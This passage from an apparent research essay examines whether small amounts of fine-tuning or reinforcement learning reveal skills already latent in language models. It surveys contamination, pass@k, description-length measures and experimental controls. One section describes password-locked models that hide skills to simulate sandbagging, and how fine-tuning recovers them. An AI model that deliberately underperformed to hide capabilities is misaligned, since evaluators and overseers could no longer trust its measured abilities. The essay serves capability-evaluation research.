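Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the improvement may have come from memorised answers. They report that Qwen2.5's training data probably included problems from MATH500 and from two American competitions, AMC and AIME, which are also popular benchmarks. A model that has memorised an answer can score well without solving the problem, and almost any training that makes it finish its responses could lead it to produce that answer. To rule this out, they generated new arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation, which no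 model could have seen. Only correct rewards reliably improved the model on these problems.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for memorisation inside the network and identifies particular layers where training seems to switch the model from reasoning to recall. It assumes that a question was leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumption is risky, because Wang and colleagues' controls show that a model can also start getting questions right by learning to finish its answers.

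If contamination explains the result, the model did learn something relevant before fine-tuning, but it would be a mistake to call that an ability to reason. Premise 2 requires a high score on new examples of the task, and a leaked test question isn't new. Thinking Machines used Llama for its main reinforcement learning experiments because Qwen's earlier training on mathematics makes it hard to tell what it learns from the rewards.

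### Can the trained model solve anything new?

Another way to find out what a base model can do is to let it try many times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, which counts a problem as solvable if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k amounts to Li and Liu's practical test with a budget of k samples.

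The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of difficult science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model's success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's when both had 128 attempts at each problem. The pattern held in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning.

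A made-up case with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves the first in 10 per cent of attempts and the second in 1 per cent, and training raises the first rate to 90 per cent but lowers the second to 0.01 per cent. The average score with one attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. The average with 256 attempts falls from 96 to 51 per cent, because the trained model rarely solves the second problem even with that many attempts.

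A model with enough attempts may guess the correct answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of the 6 on AIME. The coding results are also hard to explain by guessing, because the programs had to pass every test.

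They also found that the base model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it new ways to reason. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the whole curve above the base model's. This fits the information argument, since the stronger model's solutions provide information with every token.

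Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k, and they leave open whether much larger training runs could overtake the base model. For coding and visual reasoning, the models they used as base models had already been instruction-tuned, so those results apply to the starting checkpoint, not to pretraining alone.

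*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the problems come in a suitable order. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a position between the two, describing reinforcement learning's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make".

Suppose a hard problem requires ten decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly 10 per cent of the time. It will solve the problem about once in ten billion attempts, so no practical pass@k test will count the problem as solvable. If training raises each probability to 90 per cent, the model will succeed 35 per cent of the time. Encoding a correct solution will then take about 3.2 fewer bits per decision, or 32 fewer bits in total. By Yue and colleagues' test, this would be a new capability, although the base model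 could already make each decision correctly some of the time and the total change is only a few bytes.

Training on the hard problem alone wouldn't achieve this, because the model would almost never earn a reward. On a problem that needs only three of the decisions, it would earn a reward once in a thousand attempts. A curriculum would help because a model that first learned from such problems would have a realistic chance on harder ones that need the same decisions.

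Both sides could therefore be right, because reinforcement learning may add no step that the base model couldn't have taken and still produce solutions that the base model would never have found in practice. They would then disagree only about whether the base model had the whole skill or just its parts, and we can't tell which from the small number of bits or the small size of the adapter.

### Why excess description length doesn't transfer directly

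Donoway and colleagues define EDL for supervised training, where every example has a fixed label and new labels take fewer bits to encode as the model learns. In reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent to a label is the reward, but rewards can take more bits to encode as the model's performance improves.

Suppose a model's success rate rises from 1 to 50 per cent over 10,000 attempts. At the start, a reward takes 0.08 bits to encode on average, because it is nearly always 0. At the end it takes 1 bit. Encoding the 10,000 rewards from training therefore takes fewer than 10,000 bits, while encoding 10,000 new rewards with the final model would take 10,000. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a negative EDL, even though the model has improved greatly.

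We could instead treat the successful solutions as labels, but then the count includes all the text the model produced by itself. If one attempt in eight succeeds, identifying a successful one takes about 3 bits, while encoding its text may take 500. Both figures describe the same training data, and EDL has no rule for choosing between them.

Other parts of the reasoning do apply to reinforcement learning. The counting argument works for any kind of training if the count covers everything that came from outside the model, including the problems, the answers and the researchers' choices. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure, program length, also works because a program can include a reinforcement learning run.

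Premise 3 is harder to test because it requires a comparison with a model that lacks the capability, and such a model may never earn a reward. It would then fail however many attempts it made, so its failure wouldn't show how much information it needed. When reinforcement learning succeeds using only rewards for correct answers, the starting checkpoint must already have solved some of the training problems some of the time. That is good evidence that the checkpoint had at least part of the skill, and the evidence would be just as good if the training had used a million problems instead of one.

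## What else can make a capability cheap to reach?

Reinforcement learning on correct answers works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require this, because its examples contain solutions that the model may never have produced. If a few examples are enough, the model may already have had the skill, but there are other explanations. In some, Premise 3 is false because a model without the capability could also have learned it from little information. In others, the examples gave the model more information than it seemed, or the model improved less than it seemed. In still others, the capability was in the checkpoint, but pretraining didn't supply it, or supplied only its parts.

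### The task may be simple

A rule that can be stated briefly may take few bits to learn, whatever the model learned in pretraining. Suppose the fine-tuning examples label a number "yes" if its last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. There are 252 ways to choose five digits out of ten, so an ideal learner that considers only rules of this kind, and treats them as equally likely, needs 8 bits to learn any one of them. Learning the rule for even numbers from 8 bits therefore doesn't show that a model encountered even numbers in pretraining.

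The most obvious control is to give an untrained model the same examples. If it also succeeds, the task is simple. The randomly initialised Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1 per cent on GSM8K, so grade-school word problems are not simple in this sense. But an untrained model may fail just because it hasn't learned English. It would also fail to say whether the number of apples in a story is even, though that rule is short. This control therefore can't distinguish a pretrained model that already had the skill from one that could merely understand the question.

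Another control keeps the model and changes the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to test whether a probe reads parts of speech from a model's internal representations or learns to tag words by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appears, and trained the same kind of probe on those tags. This control task has the same inputs and possible labels as the real one. The probe can also apply what it learns to new sentences if their words occurred in training, which it couldn't do if every example had its own random label.

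Selectivity is the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and its accuracy on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 per cent of the real tags right and 92.8 per cent of the random ones, a difference of 4.5 points. A simpler, linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right but only 71.2 per cent of the random ones. Because the larger probe could learn almost any labelling of the words, its success is weaker evidence about the representation.

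Hewitt and Liang also cut the training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400. For parts of speech, smaller training sets raised selectivity and reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the real tags take fewer examples to learn than the random ones. For the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, smaller training sets greatly reduced accuracy on the real task.

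A researcher could use the same control in fine-tuning, but even a learner that knew no grammar would probably need fewer examples to learn the real tags than the random ones. Random tags have to be specified separately for each word, which takes up to 5.5 bits per word with 45 possible tags. Real tags follow patterns. For example, English words ending in "-ly" are often adverbs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That doesn't follow if the real task is just easier to learn than the random one. The review is more cautious about low selectivity, saying that it leaves open whether the probe relied on irrelevant features.

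A fairer control would be as simple as the real task. With the digit rules, an experimenter could fine-tune the same checkpoint on "even" and on a sample of the other 251 rules. If "even" takes 1 bit and the others take about 8, the model favoured "even" from the start. If they all take about 8, there is no sign that it did.

The control also has to preserve any shortcut the experimenter suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes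 in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Guessing scores 0.5 on this scale, and perfect prediction scores 1.

Fine-tuning experiments could use similar controls. In the earlier example, the correct option in a multiple-choice test tended to be the longest. An experimenter could replace every option with meaningless text of the same length and keep the labels. If fine-tuning on a few of these examples still produced a high score, the model would have learned to choose by length.

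### The model may have learned only the answer format

A model can fail a test because it answers in the wrong form. If a test has four-option questions and the checker accepts only a letter, a model that writes a sentence scores zero however much it knows. A few examples can teach it to write a letter without teaching it anything about the subject. A model that knows the subject then jumps to its true score, and one that knows nothing rises from 0 to 25 per cent by guessing.

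Part of Olmo3-7B's improvement in translation with a 3,992-bit program may have a similar explanation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues list the sizes of their scripts, and the one that runs a prompt takes 3,704 bits. If this program uses a prompt, as most of their shortest ones did, that leaves 288 bits, or 36 bytes, for the prompt. That is too little to teach the model much French, but it might be enough to show it that it should stop after translating the sentence. Extra text after a translation lowers the BLEU score, even if the translation is good.

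Format learning can also change the shape of the excess description length (EDL) curve. Donoway and colleagues show this with a toy model in which the loss has two parts. Both fall in a straight line as training proceeds, but the format part reaches zero after a few examples and the capability part takes many more. Their proposition states that EDL per example may fall at first, while the model learns the format, and then rise as it acquires the capability. The derivation in their appendix disagrees about the first phase. There, EDL per example rises from the start, while the model is learning both. (The derivation also makes this rise twice as steep as it should be, because it leaves out a negative term half as large as the positive one it keeps.)

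An exact calculation shows where the fall occurs. Suppose the format accounts for 2 bits of loss per example and takes 10 examples to learn, while the capability accounts for another 2 bits and takes 1,000.

| Examples | Bits per example from format | Bits per example from capability | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
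| 500 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

EDL per example rises, falls, rises again and finally falls. The fall described in the proposition begins only after the model has learned the format. An experiment whose smallest dataset had 10 examples would not show the first rise and would appear to confirm the proposition. If its datasets ranged only from 10 to 100 examples, it would show a steady fall, which is supposed to indicate elicitation, even though the model would be a tenth of the way through learning an entirely new skill.

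Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer tokens, which would remove the format column. When the answer is a single letter, its token also reflects the format, so the experimenter should rescale the probabilities of the permitted letters to add up to one.

Their other suggestion is to teach the format first, with worked examples in the prompt, clear instructions or instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is risky because its data may include the task itself. Using geography questions to teach the layout of a chemistry test would be safer. The experimenter could also fine-tune a copy of the model on examples with the correct format but wrong answers. If the copy improves nearly as much as the model trained on correct answers, most of the gain came from the format. Wang and colleagues' reward for any readable answer served the same purpose in reinforcement learning.

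### Pretraining may have produced a fast learner

A model can learn a task quickly because pretraining gave it useful features, such as the ability to track nested brackets, without teaching it the task itself. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much data pretraining can save in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned language models pretrained on ordinary text, then worked out how much data a network of the same size would need to reach the same loss if trained from scratch. If the pretrained model needs 1 million tokens of Python code and the untrained one needs 50 million, pretraining saves 49 million tokens, an amount they call the effective data transferred.

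When fine-tuning data were scarce, the results fitted a simple formula:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β.

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the size of the fine-tuning dataset, and N is the number of parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens into numbers. The other three symbols are constants fitted to the results. The fit in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* covers more than four orders of magnitude in model size and three in dataset size.

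Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.2. Using ten times as much fine-tuning data then multiplies the effective data transferred by 1.6, so its ratio to the fine-tuning data falls to about a sixth of what it was. For any α below 1, pretraining saves the most data relative to the size of the fine-tuning dataset when that dataset is very small. That is also when researchers are most likely to infer that the model already had the skill.

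Hernandez and colleagues describe pretraining as multiplying the fine-tuning dataset, but the multiplier doesn't show what the model learned in pretraining. A model that learns Python quickly may have already seen Python, or it may have learned from English how to connect a name with an earlier mention of it. The researchers interpret the exponents in their scaling law as measures of how general the model is and how close the two kinds of data are, both of which are matters of degree.

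Later work suggests that the saving varies a great deal between tasks. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, adds a "transfer gap" to the formula, which is small if pretraining on one kind of data helps a lot with another, and finds that the gap differs widely between datasets. In computer vision, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that performance after fine-tuning depends most on the amount of pretraining data, then on model size, while the amount of fine-tuning data has a comparatively modest effect. If that is true across many tasks, we can infer little about a particular task from the fact that it needs little fine-tuning data.

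Pretrained models can also learn arbitrary associations well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which replaces the separate probe with prompts to the model, repeated the random-tag experiment and reached 74.48 per cent accuracy, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. Pretraining can't have taught the model the random tag assignments, because the experimenters had just invented them. The study therefore questions Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. This is a problem for probing research but useful for studying fine-tuning, because the score on an arbitrary task then reflects how quickly the model learns in general.

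An experimenter can use this by fine-tuning the same checkpoint on the task of interest and on invented tasks of similar difficulty. If all of them take about 20 bits, the model is a fast learner, and the result isn't evidence of anything specific to the first task. If the real task takes 20 bits and the invented ones take 2,000, the model had a head start on the real one. That head start may still come from a related skill, as when a Spanish speaker learns Portuguese faster than an invented language. Ruling this out requires controlling what the model learned earlier.

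### The parts may be old and their combination new

Suppose a model can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and the fine-tuning data introduce a new operation, a ★ b = a × b + a. The model assigns probability only to rules that apply one of the four familiar operations to a and b, and then one of the four to the result and either a or b. There are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 such rules, and the model assigns them equal probability.

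The example 3 ★ 5 = 18 fits only one of the 32 rules, so its label takes 5 bits to encode and identifies the rule. If the model can carry out all the rules, it will now answer every other question correctly, such as 7 ★ 4 = 35.

Whether the capability was present before fine-tuning depends on what "present" means. The model could already do both steps, so Donoway and colleagues would call this elicitation. It also passes Li and Liu's practical test, because the answer 35 had a probability of 1 in 32 before fine-tuning, and a hundred samples would include it 96 per cent of the time. But the model had no information about which rule ★ stood for until it was trained on the example. If "present" means that the model could reliably compute ★, the capability was absent.

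Selecting a long chain of operations doesn't take much more information than selecting a short one. In the earlier model with 100 operations, selecting a chain of ten steps takes about 66 bits, though real networks don't combine operations this freely.

Three tests would clarify what the model learned in fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the experimenter can test each operation separately, then test the combination by spelling it out in the prompt, as in "multiply 7 by 4, then add 7". If the model succeeds at the combination, fine-tuning only had to supply the meaning of the symbol. If it can do each step but fails at the combination, it also had to learn to carry out the steps in sequence. The experimenter can then fine-tune the model on some combinations and test it on others with their instructions spelled out. An improvement on those would suggest that the model had learned something general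 about combining steps, beyond the meaning of one symbol.

### Some of the information may go uncounted

EDL doesn't count the information in the training inputs or the full procedure, which Bob is given, but both can contain a lot of information about the task. Suppose each of 100 training examples has a textbook page and a yes-or-no question, and the model is trained to predict the page as well as the answer. At 500 tokens per page and 2 bits per token, the pages contain 100,000 bits. If the model initially gives yes and no equal probability on every question, the labels contain about 100 bits. An experimenter who calculates EDL from the answers alone could report that the model learned a whole subject from fewer than 100 bits.

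The experimenter can account for the pages in the fine-tuning examples by counting them as data too, or by training only on the answers. The experimenter can also train a copy of the model on the pages without the questions. If the copy does just as well on the test, the pages supplied the skill.

The number of fine-tuning examples also leaves out the information that the experimenter's choices add. If a label carries 1 bit, choosing the best of 1,024 examples can add 10 bits, and choosing the best of 64 combinations of settings can add 6.

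These are upper limits. If a quarter of the examples work about as well as the best one, choosing a good one adds only 2 bits. If nearly all of them work, as with most of the single maths problems in Wang and colleagues' study, the choice adds almost nothing. The experimenter can avoid the problem by drawing the example at random, choosing the settings on a different task and reporting the average over many draws. The average is also a fairer estimate of the score. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs that differ only in their random seed, the best of 64 runs will typically be nearly 5 points above average.

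Program length already covers these choices. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't count the search that produced the program, and they don't need to, because there are at most 2ᵏ programs of k bits, however many a researcher tries.

They leave out the code of Python libraries, and they point out that someone could abuse this rule by hiding a solution in a library. Their own programs don't do this. The most specialised library they use, gptzip, compresses text with a language model and is unrelated to word problems or French.

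### The skill may come from a later stage of training

Even if a skill was already in the starting checkpoint of a "base" model, the model may have learned it in mid-training. Mid-training made up 29 per cent of SmolLM3's tokens before post-training, but only 2.5 per cent of Olmo3-7B's. Even a small share can contain many examples of a task. One ten-thousandth of Olmo3-7B's mid-training data is 15 million tokens, enough for 20,000 examples of the average length in *LIMA*, compared with the ten or hundred examples in a later fine-tuning run.

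Instruction data can have the same effect, as with the GSM8K and IFEval exercises in SmolLM3's post-training. If a developer mixes such data into mid-training, the "base" model will already have been trained on this kind of exercise, even if no test questions have leaked into its training data.

The control is to run the same fine-tuning from a checkpoint saved at the end of each training stage. If the task takes 100,000 bits after pretraining and 1,000 after mid-training, mid-training produced most of the reduction. This requires the intermediate checkpoints, but many developers release only the last one. Searching the training data is a weaker substitute. Finding thousands of similar problems in the mid-training data would make that stage a likely source, but a search that finds none may have missed problems that were worded differently.

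### The score may exaggerate the gain

Premise 1 requires a low score before fine-tuning, and Premise 2 requires a high score afterwards. Both scores depend on how the test grades answers that are nearly right.

Suppose half the correct answers to a set of questions are "yes". Before fine-tuning, a model gives "yes" a probability of 45 per cent when that is the correct answer and 40 per cent when it isn't. If the model is scored on whichever answer it finds more probable, it always answers "no" and scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Fine-tuning then makes "yes" slightly more likely on every question, which raises the two probabilities to about 53 and 47 per cent. The score rises to 100 per cent, while the loss falls only from 0.94 to 0.93 bits per question. The model could already tell the two kinds of question apart before fine-tuning, and comparing the probability it gave "yes" on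 each kind would have shown this.

Long problems can produce similar jumps. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it solves 11 per cent of the problems. At 95 per cent per step, it solves 60 per cent, yet a correct solution takes only about 2.5 fewer bits to encode. The model could already do most of the steps and became more reliable at them, although the jump in its score can look as if fine-tuning brought out a hidden skill.

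Partial credit exaggerates gains in a different way. Suppose each request contains five instructions and the score is the share that the model follows. A model that learns to write in lower case and avoid commas might go from following one instruction to following three, which raises its score from 20 to 60 per cent. It may still never satisfy a whole request.

To detect these effects, experimenters can report the loss and the share of fully correct answers alongside the main score, before and after fine-tuning. They also need to set the target score in advance, because if they choose it after seeing the results, they can nearly always find one that the model reaches with little information.

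### Which control exposes which explanation?

A control usually tests only one of these explanations, so a claim that the whole skill came from pretraining needs several of them.

| Other explanation | What it puts in doubt | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The task is simple | That the model had the skill | Untrained model; invented rules of the same form |
| The model learned only the format | That fine-tuning improved the skill | Score only the answer; train on the correct format with wrong answers |
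| The model learns quickly | That the model had this particular skill | Same checkpoint on invented tasks of similar difficulty |
| The parts are old and the combination is new | That the model had the whole skill | Test each part; spell out the combination in the prompt |
| Inputs or choices add information | That the information was small | Count the inputs; draw examples at random; fix settings on another task |
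| A later stage supplied the skill | That it came from pretraining | Same fine-tuning from a checkpoint at the end of each stage |
| The score hides or inflates ability | That the improvement was large | Report loss and fully correct answers; set the target in advance |

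## When a capability is known to be present, does little information suffice?

Researchers need most of these controls because they don't know what the model could do before fine-tuning. Some experimenters avoid the problem by installing a capability themselves, or by hiding one in a way that lets them check it is still there. They can then measure how much information it takes to bring the capability out. This tests Premise 3*, that a model with a capability, even a latent one, needs little information. It also helps estimate the numerator of the likelihood ratio, the probability that little information is enough when the capability is present.

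### Teaching the skill first

Pre-teaching means training a model on a skill before measuring how much information a related task needs. Donoway and colleagues preview an experiment from *Bits That Count* that pre-taught multiplication in operator notation (for example, 6 × 7 = 42). After pre-teaching, the "information thresholds" for the target task were roughly 10 to 100 times lower. Excess description length (EDL) per example also fell steadily, as expected in elicitation, instead of rising at first, as expected in teaching.

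This is better evidence than a comparison between an easy task and a hard one, because the target task stays the same and only the model's earlier training changes. *Bits That Count* therefore describes the link as causal and attributes the patterns to whether the model has "prior relevant knowledge about the task".

That phrase leaves open what the pre-teaching contributed. The model may have learned to multiply, so that the target task only required the same skill in another form. It may have learned something more general about how digits combine, which would help with other arithmetic too. Or it may have got used to giving short numerical answers, in which case other training with numbers would have helped as much. The preview lists only one control, randomly permuted labels, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

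An experimenter could separate these effects by training one copy of the model on multiplication, another on addition in the same notation, and a third on copying out numbers, all for the same number of steps. Suppose the target task takes 10,000 bits with no pre-teaching, 5,000 after copying numbers, 1,000 after addition and 200 after multiplication. Practice with numbers would account for a factor of two, arithmetic in general for a factor of five, and multiplication itself for another factor of five. If the task still took about 10,000 bits after copying and after addition, multiplication itself would account for the whole reduction. Practice with numbers alone might plausibly reduce the bits needed tenfold, especially if the answer format was unfamiliar, but a hundredfold reduction would be harder to explain that way.

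The new shape of the curve gives some evidence, beyond the size of the reduction, about what the model still had to learn. Suppose pre-teaching supplies 95 of the 100 equally common concepts in the earlier model of a task. Total EDL falls to a twentieth of what it was, but each missing concept is still as rare in the data as before, so EDL per example still rises until about 179 examples. The rise disappears only if most of what remains to be learned appears in nearly every example, such as the meaning of the target task's notation. The reported change therefore fits a model that had most of the skill and mainly had to learn how the new task asks for it. The model could still have gaps. If learning the notation takes 2 bits on the first example and each missing concept takes 1 bit, EDL per example falls throughout even with 19 of the 100 concepts missing.

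It is less clear what became 10 to 100 times smaller. Elsewhere in the same paper, Donoway and colleagues say such interventions shift *capacity* thresholds by more than a factor of ten. A capacity threshold is the EDL per parameter beyond which adapters fall behind full fine-tuning, and it is also at least 10 to 100 times lower in elicitation than in teaching. If the reported reduction refers to these thresholds, it shows that adapters on pre-taught models behaved as they do in other cases of elicitation, but not that the model reached the same score with a hundredth of the bits.

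Pre-teaching also clearly shows that a capability can take little information to elicit even when it didn't come from pretraining, because the experimenters taught the skill afterwards. The claim in *Bits That Count* that information "predicts the origins" of capabilities can therefore only be about whether a model learned a capability before or after the starting checkpoint.

### Hiding a skill behind a password

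In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) instead hid skills that their models had. They built each password-locked model in three steps.

1. They fine-tuned a capable model to do a task well. For programming, this was a model with 7 billion parameters that learned from GPT-4's solutions.
2. They trained a much weaker model, usually one with 1 billion parameters, to imitate the capable model's answers. It attempted the task but did it badly.
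3. They trained a fresh copy of the capable model's base to give the strong answers if the prompt contained a password, and the weak answers otherwise.

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Four fifths of the prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that the model wouldn't respond to just any extra sentence.

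They then fine-tuned the locked model on separate problems, without the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. They could also use the password to confirm that the skill was there. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which is about models that researchers build to hide what they know, explains why this matters. If the training that hides a capability damages it, a failure to bring it back doesn't show whether the recovery method works.

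The main tasks were programming, competition maths, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and code critiques, in which the model explains what is wrong with a program.

| Task and training data | Result |
|---|---|
| Programming or maths, good solutions | Close to full performance with very few examples, often one |
| MMLU, correct answers | Most of the performance back after a few hundred examples |
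| Code critiques, reference critiques | Fast improvement that levelled off well below full performance |
| Code critiques, written by the strong model | Close to full performance |
| Solutions from a weaker model, Llama-7B | Better than Llama-7B, but often far below full performance, however many examples |

For programming and maths, 512 examples were not much better than four. This agrees with Premise 3*, although going over the few examples many times worked best, so the amount of training was not small.

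The weak models provide a rough comparison with models that lack the skill. The weak programming model had trained on the strong model's solutions to about 384 problems, a tenth of the 3,837, and remained weak. The locked model needed only a few solutions. This fits Premise 3, that a model without the capability would have needed much more. But the weak model was also far smaller and came from another family, so the comparison doesn't show how much a 7-billion-parameter model that couldn't program would have needed.

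#### Why MMLU takes more examples

The difference between one example and a few hundred is smaller when measured in bits. As an illustration, a programming solution of 300 tokens contains 150 bits if each token contains half a bit. The answers to 300 four-option questions contain about 600 bits if the model initially gives the options equal probability. The questions are 300 times as many examples but contain only about four times as much information.

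Even so, a few hundred labels seem like more than the model should need to choose between two behaviours it already has. Suppose the strong behaviour gives each correct option a probability of 60 per cent and the weak one gives it 25 per cent. Each correct label then multiplies the odds in favour of the strong behaviour by 2.4. An ideal learner that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the strong behaviour would reach even odds after eight labels. Gradient descent is evidently less efficient. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that whole written answers are more informative than single letters and harder to memorise. If a model can lower its loss by memorising a few letters, training pushes it less strongly to switch behaviour.

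#### When the examples are poor

The Llama-7B result matters for Premise 3* because adding more examples didn't help. The locked model learned to give answers closer to Llama-7B's, including some of its errors. An evaluator who had only such examples could train on any number of them and still underestimate the model. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which fine-tuned it on examples from an earlier Claude.

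The code critiques show that the source of the examples can matter even when the examples are good. The locked model had learned its strong critiques from a model trained with a form of reinforcement learning. The reference critiques were in a different style, which the locked model probably couldn't imitate well. Using examples from the strong model it had learned from removed most of the shortfall. In real evaluations no such model exists, so the evaluator can't get the most effective examples.

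Reinforcement learning failed in a different way. In one method, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. Methods like this recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and critiques if the locked model's visible answers were occasionally right. They did worse in maths, because the 1-billion-parameter model that supplied the weak answers rarely solved a problem. Some models had learned to produce random tokens when the password was missing. Reinforcement learning generally had no good answers to reinforce in those models, yet supervised fine-tuning on good solutions needed only slightly more examples than usual. A hidden skill could therefore seem absent under reinforcement learning even when supervised fine-tuning could recover it with few examples.

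### A thin change over an intact skill

Locked skills may take little data to recover because locking changes them only slightly. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain and colleagues studied small models with known skills, which they had either built in or trained beforehand. They fine-tuned a model on a different task, then tested whether "reverse fine-tuning" would bring back an earlier skill. They found that fine-tuning often makes only a small change on top of the existing skills, which a little further training can undo.

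If that is how password locks work, the number of examples needed to open one depends on how firmly the lock is in place and is weak evidence of how complicated the skill is. A side result from Greenblatt and colleagues supports this. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised the score. Those answers couldn't have taught the skill, so the training must have disturbed the lock. The effect was much smaller than that of good examples and can't explain the main results.

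Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether the ease of unlocking depends on locking by fine-tuning. They trained networks of 18 million parameters from scratch to apply a specified sequence of functions, drawn from a set of 32 simple ones, to four digits. In the weak version of the task, half of the functions did nothing. Some networks learned the full task first and acquired a password lock later, while others trained on a mixture of strong and weak answers from the start. The networks locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent.

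That is a modest increase, and the number of examples was still small. It suggests that later fine-tuning isn't the only way to produce a hidden skill that a few examples can bring out. But the networks were tiny, and those with a lock from the start had still been trained on the full task whenever the password was present. All the password-locked models had likewise been trained to produce the whole strong behaviour, on the same task that the experimenters later tested.

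Training on the strong answers may make the strong behaviour unusually likely even in the locked model, so selecting it takes few bits. A capability that pretraining leaves latent may never have had such training. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may need much more data when good answers are less prominent in the model. They therefore regard their results as more informative about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, than about ordinary cases where a prompt fails to bring out a skill.

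Hofstätter and colleagues later used similar models to compare ways of revealing capabilities hidden behind a password. They found that fine-tuning worked best. Giving the model a few worked examples in the prompt worked fairly well, as did writing the beginning of its answer. Activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal state, was not effective. A capability that seems absent under prompting or steering may therefore appear after fine-tuning.

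### Recovering what the examples leave out

The amount of fine-tuning data matters to the argument because the data can contain much of what the model later shows. An experimenter can avoid relying on the amount by testing for something the data don't contain.

Greenblatt and colleagues did this with subjects by locking one model on both programming and maths, then fine-tuning it on 512 examples from only one of the two. Performance usually returned on both, even when each had its own password. Solutions to maths problems are a poor way to teach a model to write working programs, so the recovery is hard to explain unless the model could already program. Recovery also spread between categories of maths problems, which is less surprising because the categories share methods. On MMLU, how well it spread depended on the subject of the examples.

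Facts allow a cleaner test. In 2024, Deeb and Roger studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asked about others that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The models recovered many of these.

Such a recovery is stronger evidence than a small data requirement because it rules out the fine-tuning data as the source of the knowledge. Suppose an experimenter has the birthdays of 100 people and fine-tunes a model on 50 of them. If the birthdays are unrelated, those 50 contain no information about the rest. If the model then answers 40 of 50 four-option questions about the remaining birthdays correctly, the knowledge must have been in the checkpoint, since a model that knew none of them would do this well by guessing only about once in two quadrillion attempts.

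The amount of fine-tuning no longer matters, because even if the experimenter used a million bits and 1,000 passes over the first 50 birthdays, the data would contain no information about the others. The probability that a model without the capability would succeed therefore follows from the design of the test, whereas an argument from success after little fine-tuning needs Premise 3 and a judgement about that probability. Testing on unrelated facts is the counting argument with a random answer key, except that the length of the message doesn't matter because none of the message concerns the key.

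The test also helps determine whether the model had the whole capability or only its parts. A model might combine addition and multiplication for the first time during fine-tuning, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. But the test doesn't show which stage of training supplied the fact.

It is hard to make the two sets of facts independent. If the fine-tuning data include one twin's birthday, they also reveal the other's. Answers may also be guessable, as when three of four options are implausible. An experimenter can check for both problems by running the same fine-tuning on a model that has never encountered the facts, or by teaching invented facts to only one of two copies of a model.

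Most skills don't satisfy the independence condition. The answers to unseen multiplication problems follow the same rule as those in the fine-tuning problems, so a model that gets them right may have learned the rule from the examples. The nearest equivalent for skills is to fine-tune the model on one skill and test it on another, as in the experiment with programming and maths. The less the two skills have in common, the stronger the evidence.

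Failing to recover the missing facts tells us much less than recovering them, because fine-tuning on 50 birthdays may teach the model those birthdays without making it any more likely to output the others, even if it has already learned them.

### Present, but costly to reach

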